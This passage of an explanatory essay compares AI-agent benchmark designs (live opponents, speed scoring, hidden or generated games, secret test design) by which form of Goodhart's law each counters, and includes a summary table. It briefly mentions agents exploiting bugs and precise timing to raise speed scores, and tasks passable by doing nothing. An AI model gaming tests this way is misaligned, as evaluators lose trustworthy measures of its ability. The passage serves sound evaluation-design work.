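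On Kaggle's Game Arena, models play against one another. Live opponents offer some protection against extremal Goodhart because they can learn to beat a strange strategy that a fixed test might reward with a very high score. The test also has no maximum score as long as the opponents keep improving. The results are only relative, so if every model got worse at once, their ratings could stay the same. Testers would also need about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of its games against another, with no draws. And a developer can still build a specialist that practices against copies of itself, as DeepMind did for Go.

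SpeedrunBench measures speed, so it can still rank agents that all finish. This delays saturation but doesn't directly counter any of the four forms, and it can make the extremal one worse by rewarding agents for exploiting bugs and timing button presses precisely. ARC-AGI-3 avoids that by giving no extra credit once an agent uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, but the best agents soon reach that limit. A speed test can't avoid rewarding tricks at the fast end without losing the ability to rank agents there.

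Test designers can also keep a test's whole design secret, as Truong and colleagues discuss. ARC-AGI-3's games are hidden, but its board size, controls and scoring rule are public, which is enough for a developer to build imitations. If developers don't know whether the next test will be a grid puzzle, a card game or a negotiation, they mostly have to improve the agent in general. This is the most direct protection against adversarial Goodhart. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, such as the airline-booking tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. A company would have to trust a secret test's results, and each use would reveal something about the design to the companies whose models were tested.

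| Design | Form of Goodhart's law it mainly counters | What can still raise the score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden games unlike the public ones (ARC-AGI-3) | Adversarial | Training on imitations | Designing games and testing people |
| Generated games (GVGAI-LLM) | Regressional | Practice with the generator | Human results for each new game |
| Reshuffled games (Learn2Play Bench) | Causal | Practice on reshuffled copies | Checking that the difficulty is the same |
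| Live opponents (Kaggle Game Arena) | Extremal | Specialist training through self-play | Hundreds of games for each close pair |
| Speed in place of completion (SpeedrunBench) | None directly, but it delays saturation | Bugs and precise timing | Collecting human records |
| Secret test design (Truong and colleagues) | Adversarial | Leaks from earlier rounds | New designs, and no outside checks |

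Testers can combine several of these. For example, they could generate 20 games, reshuffle the rules just before the test, run every agent in the same general-purpose harness and publish the games afterwards so that others could look for mistakes. They could not reuse the published games, so they would need new ones for each test. Generated games would be much easier to replace than ARC-AGI-3's handmade ones.

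The buyer with the office move already has some of this protection, because no AI company has seen the firm's floor plan, its lease or its e-mails with the landlord, and none has a reason to train on them. A trial task built from those files would be harder to score than a game, but very difficult for a vendor to prepare for.
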